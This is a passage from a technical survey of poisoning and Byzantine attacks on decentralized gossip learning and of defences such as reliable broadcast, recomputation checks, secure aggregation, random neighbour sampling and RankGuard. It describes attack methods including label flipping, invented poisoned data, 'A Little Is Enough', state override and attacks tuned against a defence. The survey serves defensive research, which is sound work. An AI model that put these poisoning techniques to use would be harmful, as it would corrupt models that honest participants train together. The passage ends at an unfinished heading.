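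The experiments used ten nodes, one of them poisoned. They varied how unevenly the MNIST digits were split among the nodes and how many labels the attacker flipped. Plain averaging did best at the most uneven split, no matter how many labels the attacker flipped. At a slightly less uneven split, it did best except when the attacker flipped all its labels. When all nodes had the same mix of digits, softmax regression was clearly less accurate with plain averaging than with the robust rules.

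### Why the network's shape drops out

In January 2026 the same four researchers extended the result to gossip training in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*. They assume that the poisoned nodes follow the protocol, that gradients change smoothly, and that A and ζ are limited. Their proof uses gradients computed on all of a node's data instead of random batches.

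As in training without attackers, only the gradients move the mean of all the models. Poisoned nodes average correctly too, so this holds for the whole network and not just its honest part. If g_H is the average honest gradient and g_P the average poisoned one, the mean moves along

(1 − δ)g_H + δg_P = g_H + δ(g_P − g_H)

The second part has length at most δA, and squaring this bound gives δ²A², the same error as with a server. The calculation does not use links or positions.

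They do affect how long training takes. The guarantee holds only after on the order of 1/γ² rounds, where γ is the spectral gap of the whole network, including poisoned nodes. On a ring of 100 nodes with equal weights, 1/γ² is about 580,000. In a shorter run, the attacker's neighbours can have much worse models than the other nodes.

Robust rules have no such cancellation, because each node decides for itself what to discard. Their error bound is

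(q²/(1 − c − 4q)² + u²) ζ²

Here q measures how far the rule's output can stray from an average of the honest inputs, c grows as the honest nodes' network becomes sparser, and u measures how unequally the rule ends up weighting the honest nodes. The bound holds only if c + 4q is below 1. For the best rule among those that return the majority value whenever most inputs are identical, the error is of order δ_max²ζ², where δ_max is now the largest share of poisoned models in the set that any honest node averages, which includes its own model.

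When A and ζ are of the same order, the comparison depends on δ and δ_max. One poisoned node on the ring of 100 gives δ = 1/100 and δ_max = 1/3, whose squares differ by a factor of about 1,100. That factor overstates the case for plain averaging, because the lower bound for robust rules comes from specially built networks in which δ_max is never larger than δ. The theorem therefore compares worst cases over many networks, and doesn't prove that a robust rule must do worse than plain averaging on a particular network where δ_max is larger than δ. The lower bound also doesn't cover clipping, which never ignores a minority completely.

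### Three small networks

The case for plain averaging on particular networks therefore depends on experiments. In the main ones, ten nodes trained softmax regression on MNIST, and ResNet18 (a standard image network) on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). One node reversed the order of its labels, so on MNIST 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on.

In the "two-castle" graph, the poisoned node's neighbours are linked to almost everyone, so δ_max is only 1/9. In the line, the poisoned node splits the honest nodes into two parts. In the fan, the nine honest nodes form a line and the poisoned node is linked to all of them, so δ_max is 1/3. The robust rules included the trimmed mean, the geometric median, two forms of clipping, IOS, and FABA. FABA, the server-based rule from which IOS was derived, repeatedly drops the model furthest from the average.

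| Graph | Same mix of data | Mildly different data | No classes in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-castle | All methods close to training without an attack | FABA and IOS best | Plain averaging among the best |
| Line | All methods close to training without an attack | Every method loses accuracy | Plain averaging best |
| Fan | Robust rules such as IOS beat plain averaging | Robust rules start to lose accuracy | Plain averaging best |

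The harm a robust rule can do is clearest on the line network, where the poisoned node is the only route between the two parts. That node still averages correctly, so its model passes on what each part has learned, and a rule that rejects the model also rejects everything it relays. When the nodes had no classes in common, the trimmed mean, FABA, IOS and the geometric median all lost a great deal of accuracy on the line.

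The two-castle graph is a weaker test, since δ² and δ_max² are 0.010 and 0.012. The experiment on this graph trained a larger network, ResNet34, on the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. Plain averaging did worse than the robust rules on the two more even data splits, but came second to the geometric median on the most uneven split. Plain averaging stayed in the top three with two or three poisoned nodes out of ten, or one out of 20 or 30.

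The most uneven split also makes the attack milder. Each node holds one digit, so only the poisoned node has images of its digit. Its false labels contradict no honest node's data, and even a rule that excluded the attacker perfectly would never learn that digit. The tests therefore mostly measure how well each method preserves accuracy on the other nine. An attacker whose data overlapped with a few honest nodes' data could do more harm. Plain averaging had no clear advantage in the mildly different split, where some overlap exists.

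These results also do not apply to backdoors, because the theorem limits only the gradient on honest data, and a model with a backdoor can perform well on that data.

### Can false data imitate any false message?

In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) reached a result that seems to imply that an attacker who can only corrupt data is no weaker than one who can send false gradients. They studied personalized federated learning, where each user trains a separate model and a penalty pulls it towards a shared global one. They proved that if an attacker can steer the global model to a target by sending false gradients that converge, then some dataset brings the global model as close to that target as the attacker likes.

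The proof converts an attack with false gradients into an attack with false data in two steps. Once the false gradients have settled, the attacker can instead report a fixed false model that has the same effect on the global model. The attacker then invents enough examples, labelled as the false model would label them, for honest training to produce that model.

They tried this on MNIST against ten honest users with 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the global model to classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. It succeeded with 2,000 invented images, equal to 3.3% of the honest data. It placed them close to the boundaries between classes, where each example has the most effect on training.

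The two lines of work conflict less than their titles suggest, because they allow the attacker different data. Farhadkhani and colleagues let the attacker invent images, including ones with impossible pixel values. An attack restricted to normal pixel values worked equally well but needed far more images. The attacker could supply them because a user's influence in this system grows with the number of examples, whereas Peng and colleagues give every node the same number. Invented data can make A so large that Peng and colleagues' δ²A² bound is too loose to be useful.

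The equivalence between corrupting data and corrupting updates requires convex error functions, in which any local minimum is also a global one, so for deep networks it covers at most the last layer. It applies only to the model an attack finally produces, not to the steps training takes to get there. It also assumes a server with one global model, so it doesn't show how a gossip attacker who can only corrupt data could imitate sending different updates to different neighbours.

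A later paper, *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024), defends robust rules more directly. It proves that with f of n nodes poisoned, no method can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n)ζ², where ζ² is now the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean. The trimmed mean with momentum achieves that order even against Byzantine nodes, so protecting against the stronger attacker worsens the guaranteed error by at most a constant factor for the class of error functions studied.

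Much of the apparent gap between this bound and the smaller δ²ζ² of Peng and colleagues comes from how each paper measures heterogeneity. Suppose a small share δ of the honest nodes is at distance D from the rest. The average squared distance is about δD², so the 2024 bound is of order δ × δD² = δ²D². Peng and colleagues' bound uses the largest distance, about D, so it is also of order δ²D². With a server and few attackers, theory gives little reason to prefer either method. In gossip training, a robust rule must tolerate δ_max instead of δ, and δ_max can be many times larger on a sparse network.

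### When to assume the weaker attacker

Assuming that attackers can only corrupt their data is reasonable when something prevents them from changing the software. Attestation, in which secure hardware certifies the program a node is running, could do this, but it has to cover the averaging, the weights and message sending as well as the gradients. Attestation doesn't stop data poisoning because, as Farhadkhani and colleagues note, an attacker can hand over its whole poisoned dataset and prove that it did every calculation correctly.

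The software should therefore also reject impossible values and give each node equal influence however many examples it has, because the invented images exploited the lack of these two safeguards. Plain averaging is safer when the participants are known, such as a fixed group of hospitals, because its error depends on the poisoned share of the whole network and an outsider can't raise that share by adding nodes. Even then, plain averaging is better only if the honest nodes' data differ greatly. If their data are similar, robust rules discard little useful information and usually give more accurate models.

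Using plain averaging against an attacker who can alter messages can do much more harm than using a robust rule that isn't needed. With an unneeded robust rule, the network may fail to learn from its most unusual members, as when accuracy stopped near 50% on the dumbbell with divided digits. With plain averaging, it may lose every honest model. In the fan, where plain averaging did best, the poisoned node receives all nine honest models and has a link to every honest node. If it got around the attestation, it could use state-override to replace all nine models in a single round.

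Clipping is a possible compromise when designers are unsure. It also fell behind plain averaging on the fan with MNIST, but it lets every neighbour keep some influence and forces an attacker to take over gradually. That leaves time to notice the attack if somebody is checking the models during training.

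## Can the nodes jointly rebuild the checks a server provided?

The nodes can rebuild most of these checks, but the replacements need things that gossip training is meant to avoid, such as links between all nodes, shared training data or far more traffic. None of these replacements can reliably detect whether a plausible update from private data is poisoned.

| What a server provides | What can replace it | What the replacement needs |
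|---|---|---|
| Each node's update exists in only one version | Reliable broadcast | Links between all nodes and a known list of members |
| One party could check the nodes' work | Nodes recompute randomly chosen updates | Training data that everyone can see |
| One party compares all the updates | Every node collects almost all of them | Repeated exchanges between all nodes |
| Nodes don't see each other's updates | Joint computation on hidden updates | Heavy traffic and, in large networks, trustworthy committees |

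### One version of each message

Nodes can catch inconsistent updates by comparing what they received. In an example from *When Distributed Consensus Meets Wireless Connected Autonomous Systems* (2023), one of three nodes sends different values to the other two. These two detect the difference when they pass on what they received, although a lost packet delays one of them by a round. Both then ignore the sender's data.

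Comparison alone doesn't show who is at fault, because the node that passed on a value could have changed it. Digital signatures solve this. A node signs its messages with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Relay Protocol for Approximate Byzantine Consensus* (2020) assumes that a Byzantine node can send mismatched messages but can't forge an honest node's signature. Two different models signed by the same node for the same round are therefore proof of cheating. Nodes can find the mismatch by exchanging signed hashes instead of whole models. A hash is a short fingerprint of a model, and different models have different hashes.

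Every participant must know which public key belongs to which participant, and a path of honest nodes must connect the nodes that received the messages. On a ring of 100 nodes, the attacker's two neighbours can compare hashes only along the 98 links that avoid the attacker. If hashes move one link per round, the neighbours learn about the mismatch 98 rounds late.

Reliable broadcast prevents nodes from accepting different versions in the first place. Gabriel Bracha published the standard protocol in the 1980s, and the distributed-computing blog Decentralized Thoughts (2020) explains how it works among n nodes, f of them Byzantine:

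1. The sender sends its model to every node.
2. Each node echoes the first model it receives from the sender to every node.
3. A node votes for a model once n − f nodes have echoed it, or once f + 1 nodes have voted for it.
4. A node accepts a model once n − f nodes have voted for it.

Suppose there are four nodes, and D, which is Byzantine, sends 0 to A and 10 to B and C. A model needs three echoes to be accepted. The value 0 can get only two, from A and D, while 10 gets three if D echoes it. The honest nodes therefore either all eventually accept 10 or accept nothing. In general, if fewer than a third of the nodes are Byzantine, any two groups of n − f nodes share at least one honest member. That member echoes only one model, so two different models can't both collect enough echoes.

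The protocol needs no signatures, but every pair of nodes needs a link on which each can be sure who is sending. The number of messages grows with the square of n because every node sends its echo and its vote to every other node. Decentralized Thoughts (2022) describes a weaker protocol in which some honest nodes may accept the message while others accept nothing. It also takes a number of messages proportional to n².

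With 100 nodes and a model of 100,000 parameters, or 0.4 MB, broadcasting one node's model means sending about 20,000 copies, or 8 GB. If all 100 nodes broadcast their models, one training round uses 800 GB of traffic. Plain averaging on a complete network needs about 4 GB.

Newer protocols avoid most of this traffic by sending short hashes in place of most of the copies. The main algorithm in *Efficient Byzantine Reliable Broadcast in the Failure Case* (Locher, 2025) needs only about twice the total traffic of sending a large model once to every node, although the number of short messages still grows with n². Locher also points out that in earlier protocols a Byzantine sender can start broadcasts that never finish, which can waste up to a third of all bandwidth when nodes take turns sending. In his algorithm, nodes forward the model only after exchanging hashes to confirm that the broadcast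 will succeed.

Random sampling can also reduce the number of messages. *Scalable Byzantine Reliable Broadcast* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) describes a protocol in which each node listens to a random sample of the others, and its workload grows only with the logarithm of n. The chance of failure can be as low as 10⁻¹⁶ in systems with thousands of nodes. However, the proof assumes that attackers don't know which honest nodes are communicating, whereas research on gossip training usually assumes that attackers know everything.

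Reliable broadcast gives the nodes a single version of each update, as the server did. This stops the sandtrap and dissensus attacks when they depend on sending each victim a different message. But it doesn't replace the server's ability to reject a bad update, because it doesn't check what a message contains. On a complete network with plain averaging, all nodes compute the same average, and a single poisoned update sent to every node can still override every model.

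### Recomputing a random sample of the work

If all the training data is public, nodes can check whether an update came from honest training. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol for volunteers who train one large model together. A public random seed determines which examples each node uses in each step, so anyone can recompute that node's gradient.

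The protocol is a form of All-Reduce. With 16 nodes, each node is responsible for one sixteenth of the gradient and combines everyone's values for that part using a clipping rule. Before sending its gradient, a node broadcasts signed hashes of it, so it can't change the gradient later without being detected.

After each step, the nodes jointly generate random numbers that nobody can predict or control. These numbers select one or more validators and a node for each to check. A validator recomputes that node's gradient instead of doing its own training. If the result doesn't match the hashes, the validator accuses the node, and everyone else repeats the calculation. The nodes then expel the accused node if it cheated, or the accuser if the accusation was false.

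A node could also cheat when it combines its part of the gradient. If x is the correct result and g_i is node i's contribution, the clipped differences must cancel:

Σ_i clip(g_i − x, τ) = 0

Checking this directly would mean sending every contribution to every node. Instead, the nodes draw a random direction z after the result is fixed. Each node broadcasts one number, the inner product of z with its own clipped difference, and everyone checks that these numbers add up to zero. A wrong result would almost certainly give a nonzero total unless other nodes broadcast false numbers, which random checks can catch.

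Some violations, such as failing to send a message on time, leave no evidence. A node can have the offender removed, but it must leave as well. With 7 Byzantine nodes among 16, removing one such pair leaves at most 6 among 14, so the Byzantine share falls slightly even if a Byzantine node requested the removal.

In tests with an image classifier, the 7 Byzantine nodes behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked together. The others usually expelled them all within 150 steps. One validator per step was enough against every attack tested except A Little Is Enough, which required two, or an eighth of the computing power. With strong clipping, accuracy then quickly returned to its pre-attack level. Without attackers, the protocol's final accuracy was at most 0.6 percentage points below that of ordinary All-Reduce. Gorbunov and colleagues also trained a language model, ALBERT-large, on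 16 machines, 7 of them malicious. After the attacks, the model recovered in much less time than retraining from the start would have taken.

The extra traffic is small. Each node sends and receives data proportional to d + n², where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of nodes. With 100 nodes, n² is 10,000, which is small compared with d for a model that has millions of parameters.

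The check also catches nodes that flip labels, because their gradients don't match the public data. It can't catch poison that is already in the public dataset, since every honest node would compute the same poisoned gradient. And it doesn't work for hospitals or phones with private data, because nobody else can recompute their updates.

Gorbunov and colleagues assume that fewer than half the nodes are Byzantine and that every node can reach every other. Their system trains a single global model, keeps a membership list and can expel participants, much like a server-based system, but no single machine controls it.

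### Giving every node the server's view

When data is private, nodes can still compare almost all the updates, as a server would. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) reduces this to a problem called averaging agreement. Honest nodes start with different vectors and must bring them close together without moving far from their average. If D is the largest starting distance between two honest vectors, the method must reduce that distance to at most D/2^N, where the nodes choose N. It must also keep the average within C × D of its starting point, where C is a constant. A smaller C leaves attackers less room to bias the result.

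Each training round uses averaging agreement twice. The nodes first use it to combine their gradients, with N increasing slowly during training, and take a training step. They then use it on their models to keep the models from drifting apart. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that collaborative learning and averaging agreement are equivalent, so a limit on C for one also applies to the other.

In their setting, an attacker can delay messages for any length of time. A node can't wait for all n vectors because f Byzantine nodes may never send theirs. Two honest nodes might therefore work from quite different sets of vectors.

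One of their two methods solves this with reliable broadcast and a "witness" mechanism. Each node sends the others a list of n − f vectors it has received, then waits until it has received every vector on n − f of these lists. Any two honest nodes will have completed at least one list from the same honest node, so they have at least n − f vectors in common. Each then applies the trimmed mean. The method tolerates just under one third of nodes being Byzantine, the most any method can.

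The other method averages the group of vectors that are closest together. It needs at least 6f + 1 nodes but gives a much better guarantee. With 100 nodes, 10 of them Byzantine, its bound on the squared gradient is about 0.5K², compared with 18K² for the trimmed mean, where K is the largest difference between two honest nodes' gradients. However, choosing which 10 of 90 vectors to leave out means searching almost six trillion combinations.

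In tests with ten nodes that held similar data, the closest-group method completed training steps up to 1.7 times more slowly than plain averaging. The broadcast method was more than ten times slower. Both were set to tolerate one Byzantine node, but the tests measured speed and convergence, not resistance to attacks.

These methods have every node do the server's work, so each node sees the updates a server would see. They assume that every node can communicate directly with every other and that no node can impersonate an honest one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that filtering outliers may exclude minorities whose data is very different, a weakness these methods share with a server's robust aggregation rule.

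### What neighbours can learn from an update

A node that can inspect more updates can filter them better, but it can also learn more about other nodes' data. Pasquini and colleagues showed that a node can reconstruct private images while following the protocol exactly.

An attacker linked to the victim and all of the victim's neighbours can use their messages from the previous round to calculate the average from which the victim started. Subtracting this average from the victim's new message leaves only the victim's latest training step, which depends directly on the examples in its batch. Pasquini and colleagues used this method to reconstruct images from a batch of 16. The reconstructions were as good as those a server could make from the same batch while following the protocol.

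An attacker with fewer links can still try to guess whether a particular example was in a neighbour's training data. This is easier than in server-based training because a gossip node's model depends mostly on its own data and that of nearby nodes. In a line of five nodes that average equally, an update from one end has a weight of only 1/54 when it first reaches the other, compared with 1/5 under a server. Until the gossip nodes' models agreed, guesses about neighbours' data were more accurate than those a participant could make under a server.

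Adding links between nodes dilutes each node's own data, but it also gives attackers more models to compare. Secure aggregation hides those models, and on a complete network it gives as much privacy against nodes that follow the protocol as training with a server does. But every node then has to communicate as much as a server would, and encryption adds further overhead. On a sparse network, colluding nodes can still recover a model by subtracting overlapping sums.

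Pasquini and colleagues therefore concluded that gossip training needs a fully connected network to be private, which removes gossip's practical advantage over a server. Their main tests used image classifiers on networks of about 36 nodes, and leakage was even greater in tests with up to 128 nodes.

### Why privacy and robustness conflict

Robust aggregation can increase the privacy risk. Clipping, for example, keeps a node's model closer to its own data. Pasquini and colleagues tested this with an "echo" attack, in which the attacker sends a victim's updates back to the victim so that the victim's model memorizes its training data. The clipping defence of He and colleagues tended to make such attacks more effective.

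Hiding the updates makes poisoned ones harder to remove. If secure aggregation reveals only that three updates add up to −90, nobody can tell that they were 4, 6 and −100, so nobody can remove the −100.

Another option is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to limit what a result can reveal about any one participant. If nodes add the noise before sending their updates, honest updates vary more, which makes malicious ones harder to detect. Suppose 90 honest nodes each add noise with variance s², and there are 10 Byzantine nodes. Averaging the honest updates would reduce the noise variance to s²/90. But by the lower bound that Bareilles and colleagues proved for any robust rule, the noise raises the worst-case squared error attackers can force by s²/8, about 11 times as much.

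Later protocols try to avoid this conflict with secure multiparty computation, in which nodes calculate a result together without seeing each other's inputs. A common building block is secret sharing. To share the number 7 among three nodes, the owner could give them 3, 9 and 5, which add up to 17, where only the last digit counts. Any two of these shares reveal nothing about the 7. Nodes can add hidden numbers by adding their shares, but multiplying or comparing them takes extra messages.

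### Filtering updates by direction

*Privacy-Preserving Aggregation for Decentralized Learning with Byzantine-Robustness* (Ghavamipour, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces SecureDL, which uses secret sharing to filter updates by their direction. It measures the cosine similarity between updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite ones. It excludes updates with suspicious directions and rescales the rest to the same length, so no node gains influence by sending a huge update. Each node sees only the combined result.

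These calculations require comparisons, square roots and divisions, which are hard to compute efficiently on shared numbers. The protocol approximates each division by repeating a series of multiplications and additions about 15 times.

Ghavamipour and colleagues report that SecureDL works on four image datasets even when 80% of nodes are Byzantine. This result can't extend to every attack, because no robust aggregation rule can guarantee protection against all attacks when half the inputs are Byzantine. *Giskard*, the paper on a competing protocol, also notes that filtering by cosine similarity isn't formally guaranteed to be robust. A poisoned update can point in nearly the same direction as honest ones and still do harm over many rounds.

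SecureDL keeps updates private even if most nodes are dishonest, because recovering a shared number requires every share. For the same reason, a node that withholds its share could block the calculation. The protocol replaces the server with a joint computation among all the nodes, so it scales poorly. It also adds no noise to the combined result, so that result could still reveal something about the data.

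### Finding a median by counting

Giskard, from June 2026, divides the work among small committees and computes an approximate median for each parameter. Finding a median normally requires sorting, which is inefficient when the numbers are hidden. Giskard instead repeatedly counts how many values are at or below a public threshold, with each node submitting a 0 or a 1.

Suppose four honest nodes hold 1, 2, 3 and 5, a fifth node is Byzantine, and all values must be between −8 and 8. The search moves down when at least three nodes answer 1, and up otherwise.

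| Threshold | Honest nodes answering 1 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The search moves up, whatever the attacker answers |
| 4 | 3 | The search moves down, whatever the attacker answers |
| 2 | 2 | The attacker's answer decides |

If the attacker answers 0 at the last threshold, one more question puts the result between 2 and 3. If it answers 1, the result is between 1 and 2. The attacker can't push the result outside the range of the honest values, because it changes each count by at most one.

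Before training, the nodes agree on a random seed that assigns them to committees arranged in a tree. Each search step then works as follows:

1. Every node compares its parameters with the thresholds and splits its answers into shares for a committee at the bottom of the tree.
2. The committee checks that each hidden answer b is 0 or 1 by calculating b(1 − b), which must be zero. It replaces invalid answers with 0 and adds up the rest.
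3. Committees pass the hidden totals up the tree in newly created shares.
4. The top committee adds random noise, reveals only the noisy total and sends the next threshold back down.

The protocol adds noise after the counting, so the noise doesn't spread out honest updates before the robust rule is applied. The noise can still make a close count come out wrong, so stronger privacy reduces the number of attackers the protocol can tolerate.

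The proof assumes that messages arrive within a known time, that every node has a verified public key, that fewer than a quarter of all nodes are Byzantine, and that the attackers are fixed before the protocol starts. The last assumption is strong because the nodes keep the same committees throughout training, which gives an attacker time to find and hack their members. With 24 attackers among 100 nodes and no added noise, each parameter of the result is within about 1.7 standard deviations of the honest mean, plus a small rounding error.

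### What Giskard costs and how well it works

The *Giskard* paper uses a model of its implementation to estimate communication. When 10% of nodes are Byzantine, the busiest node would send and receive 392 GB in a network of 1,000 nodes and 1.99 TB in a network of a million. A single-committee design would need up to 722 times as much communication per node in the largest network, although its total traffic would be slightly lower.

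These figures are for the median of one parameter. The amount of data is proportional to the number of parameters, so for a model with 100,000 of them, the busiest node would need to handle about 39 million GB per round, even with only 1,000 nodes. Generating the noise accounts for most of the data in the largest network. The amount of data also rises steeply as the share of attackers approaches a quarter, because the committees have to be larger.

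The accuracy tests ran without encryption on 100 nodes, 25 of them Byzantine, which is one more than the protocol allows. The attackers could see every honest update, which Giskard would normally hide. The table shows the highest accuracy reached during training with Giskard's median and with CAF, a newer robust rule.

| Data | Median, inner product manipulation | CAF, inner product manipulation | Median, A Little Is Enough | CAF, A Little Is Enough |
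|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, very uneven | 18% | 97% | 84% | 98% |
| MNIST, moderately uneven | 96% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, moderately uneven | 21% | 59% | 31% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10, nearly even | 57% | 70% | 48% | 70% |

Giskard's median works well on handwritten digits unless the data is very uneven, but poorly on colour photographs. CAF is more accurate in every comparison, but its calculations would be too demanding to run on hidden updates.

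Giskard does better when the comparison includes privacy. In a simulation with 11,850 nodes, 24% of them Byzantine, it was the most accurate method in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and privacy level. Under inner product manipulation at the weakest privacy level (ε = 100), it reached 63.1% accuracy, compared with 16.0% for CAF when each node added its own noise. That level gives almost no formal protection. Even at ε = 10, removing one participant's data could make some results about 22,000 times more or less likely.

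Giskard partly counters the conclusion that private training needs a fully connected network. No node has to exchange messages with every other, and all nodes receive the same noisy result, so two colluding nodes have no overlapping sums to subtract. But the committees still combine everyone's updates into one model, as a server would, and this takes far more communication than using a trusted server. With a trusted server, each node would send one number and receive one number per parameter.

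## What happens in open networks where neighbours change and strangers can join?

In an open network, nodes often draw new neighbours at random in every round. An attacker then can't choose a victim and stay next to it, and the share of attackers among an honest node's neighbours is, on average, no higher than in the whole network. Attackers can still sometimes outnumber a node's honest neighbours by chance. Nodes can make this rare by drawing more neighbours, but only if the draw is fair and nobody takes part under several names. Where strangers can join freely, an attacker can break both conditions, and a node can't then safely assume any limit on how many of its neighbours are attackers.

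### Drawing new neighbours every round

Drawing neighbours at random each round removes much of the advantage an attacker gains from its position. To keep a sandtrap victim isolated, an attacker must send it a message in every round. If each of 100 nodes draws 5 of the other 99, a victim draws a given attacker in only about 5% of rounds. The spectral heterogeneity attack widens a split along the network's weakest cut, but random draws leave no lasting cut to widen. However, the attacker can now reach every node. Over 100 rounds, an honest node has a 99% chance of drawing a given attacker at least once.

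Suppose that 10 of the 100 nodes are Byzantine. An honest node that draws 5 neighbours gets half an attacker on average, and in 58% of rounds it gets none. The chance of a bad draw follows from counting. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the chance of drawing exactly k attackers is

C(10, k) × C(89, 5 − k) / C(99, 5)

Adding this up for k = 3, 4 and 5 gives 488,862 bad draws out of 71,523,144, or about 0.7%. Because 90 honest nodes draw in every round, the chance that at least one of them gets three or more attackers in a given round is 1 − (1 − 0.0068)^90, or about 46%. Attackers are then a majority of that node's neighbours and supply at least half of the six models it combines, including its own. A robust aggregation rule that depends on an honest majority can fail in this case.

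As a node draws more neighbours, attackers quickly become less likely to supply at least half of the models it combines. The table shows how often this happens with the same 100 nodes and 10 attackers.

| Neighbours drawn | Attackers needed | Chance for one node in one round | Chance for any honest node in 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.7% | Almost certain |
| 10 | 6 | 0.003% | 46% |
| 15 | 8 | 0.00015% | 3% |

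The average share of attackers is about 10% in every row, and only the spread around it changes. The spread matters because a defence has to withstand the worst draw of the whole run.

### Asking for models instead of accepting them

These odds assume that the receiver chooses whose models it gets. In pull-based gossip, a node draws its neighbours and asks each for its model. In push-based gossip, the sender chooses, and a Byzantine node can ignore the limit on recipients. If the 90 honest nodes each push to 5 others, an honest node receives an average of about 4.5 honest models per round. The ten attackers can each push to every node in every round, so an honest node also receives ten poisoned models, more than twice the average number of honest ones. A receiver could accept only the first five models, but the attackers would try to send theirs first.

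RPEL, the method in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, uses pulling for this reason. Each node takes a training step with momentum, pulls models from s random nodes and combines them with its own using a robust rule. The rule takes as input the number of models that might be poisoned, b̂. RPEL sets b̂ high enough that, with high probability, no honest node draws more than b̂ attackers in any round of the run. The ratio b̂/(s + 1) is the "effective adversarial fraction" and must stay below one half.

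With 100 nodes, 10 attackers, 15 draws and 200 rounds, b̂ is 7, so each node has to guard against 7 poisoned models out of 16, or 44%, although it usually receives one or two. With more than ten attackers the fraction passes one half and the method fails. A server that compared all 100 updates could tolerate far more. The convergence theorem shows the cost in another way. Up to constants, the error that remains after long training is

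(b̂ + 1)/(s + 1) × ζ²

where ζ² again stands for heterogeneity. The factor is 0.5 with 15 draws and 0.11 if every node pulls from all the others. The guarantee therefore pays for rare bad draws throughout the run, even though most rounds are much safer.

Random draws become more attractive as the network grows, because the number of neighbours each node needs rises only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. In a simulation with 100,000 nodes, 10,000 of them Byzantine, 30 random neighbours were enough to keep an honest majority at every honest node for 200 rounds. By the same counting as before, the chance of even one failure in such a run is about 6%. The sufficient condition in the paper's lemma is much stricter, requiring about 635 neighbours for 95% confidence. A fixed network whose links an attacker could choose would need at least 20,001 neighbours per node, since all 10,000 attackers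 might attach to the same node.

Nobody has trained a model at that scale with RPEL, and the training experiments used small image classifiers and up to 100 nodes. On CIFAR-10 with 20 nodes, 3 of them attackers, nodes that pulled from 6 others reached close to 75% accuracy, as good as when they pulled from all 19. RPEL also did better than robust rules on fixed random networks with the same number of links, especially when links were few. But the comparison suits RPEL, which assumes that every node can reach every other equally easily, that all nodes work in step, and that each draw is uniform over the whole network, none of which holds for a sensor with a weak radio.

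### When models arrive one at a time

Phones and home computers are rarely all online at the same time, so gossip among them is often asynchronous. A node trains when it has new data and sends its model to a few random recipients, which merge it with their own as soon as it arrives. No node waits for another, so a node that leaves does not hold up the rest.

A node that receives one model at a time can't compare it with other incoming models, as most robust rules require. The order of arrival also matters. If a node averages each incoming model equally with its own, the latest sender always has a weight of 1/2, however many honest models came before. An attacker that sends the same model three times in a row ends up with a weight of 7/8.

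In *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (June 2026), Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues studied search engines without a central operator. Each user's computer trains a model to rank search results, using that user's clicks, and sends the model to seven random nodes after every search. They called robustness in this kind of training an open problem, since earlier defences for decentralized training assume synchronous rounds.

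Their defence, RankGuard, tests each incoming model on the recipient's own past searches. For every past search, it calculates how much better the new model explains the user's clicks than the current one does. Clicks on results near the top count for less, because people click on those whether or not they are relevant. If X is the improvement for one search and Q the number of past searches, the node computes

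t = √Q × (mean of X) / (standard deviation of X)

and gives the incoming model a weight of

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−4t))

Suppose a poisoned model is slightly worse than the node's own, with a mean improvement of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2. After 9 searches, t is −0.3 and the poisoned model still gets a weight of 23%. After 100 searches, t is −1 and the weight falls below 2%, because the same small difference is stronger evidence over a longer history.

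The main tests used 100 nodes, 20 of them malicious, and 30,000 searches in all. The malicious nodes either trained on clicks that favoured irrelevant results or used versions of two known attacks, A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation. The table shows results on one of four datasets, for users who click on every relevant result. A score of 1 means the top ten results are in the ideal order.

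| Defence | False clicks | A Little Is Enough | Inner product manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankGuard | 0.404 | 0.391 | 0.392 |
| FLTrust | 0.403 | 0.400 | 0.317 |
| Clipping | 0.366 | 0.247 | 0.240 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.228 |
| None | 0.089 | 0.245 | 0.219 |

FLTrust, originally designed for servers, compares the direction of an incoming update with that of the node's own training. Nodes that never exchanged models scored 0.326, so training alone beat both clipping and the trimmed mean under two of the three attacks. Nodes given the identities of the malicious participants scored 0.415. RankGuard was best or tied for best in 28 of the 36 combinations of dataset, user type and attack.

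Clipping and trimming fail here partly because they work on small random samples. To use these rules, a node had to store incoming models until it had seven. With 20% of senders malicious, a batch of seven would be expected to contain one or two bad models, but about 15% of batches contain three or more. The rules were given the true share of attackers in the tests, but that doesn't prevent such batches.

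RankGuard was weakest where clicks were least informative. On a dataset with many candidate results per search and users who click on almost anything, it scored between 0.274 and 0.303, about the same as training alone (0.287). Nodes that knew which nodes were attackers scored 0.531. When a node can't tell whether a model helps, it loses most of the benefit of collaboration, but the attackers also gain little.

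Gregoriadis and colleagues also built an attack against their own defence, RankGuard. The attacker knows the victim's model and full click history, trains a model that fits those clicks well, and then steers it in a harmful direction while keeping its weight α high. Under this attack, RankGuard did worse than training alone. They countered the attack by testing each incoming model on a random 20% of past searches, so that the attacker could no longer calculate α exactly. After 17,500 searches, this raised the score from 0.28 to above 0.4. However, the attacker had the advantage until each user had made roughly 80 to 150 searches, which leaves newcomers exposed for a long time.

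The tests leave out flooding, the most obvious abuse of push gossip, because malicious nodes took turns like everyone else and never sent a victim extra models. Taking turns also kept the honest models close together, which reduced the version of A Little Is Enough used against RankGuard to little more than random noise. The convergence theorem doesn't make up for the missing test, because it assumes that the weight α has the same average for every pair of nodes, while a working defence should give honest and malicious senders very different weights.

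### One attacker with many names

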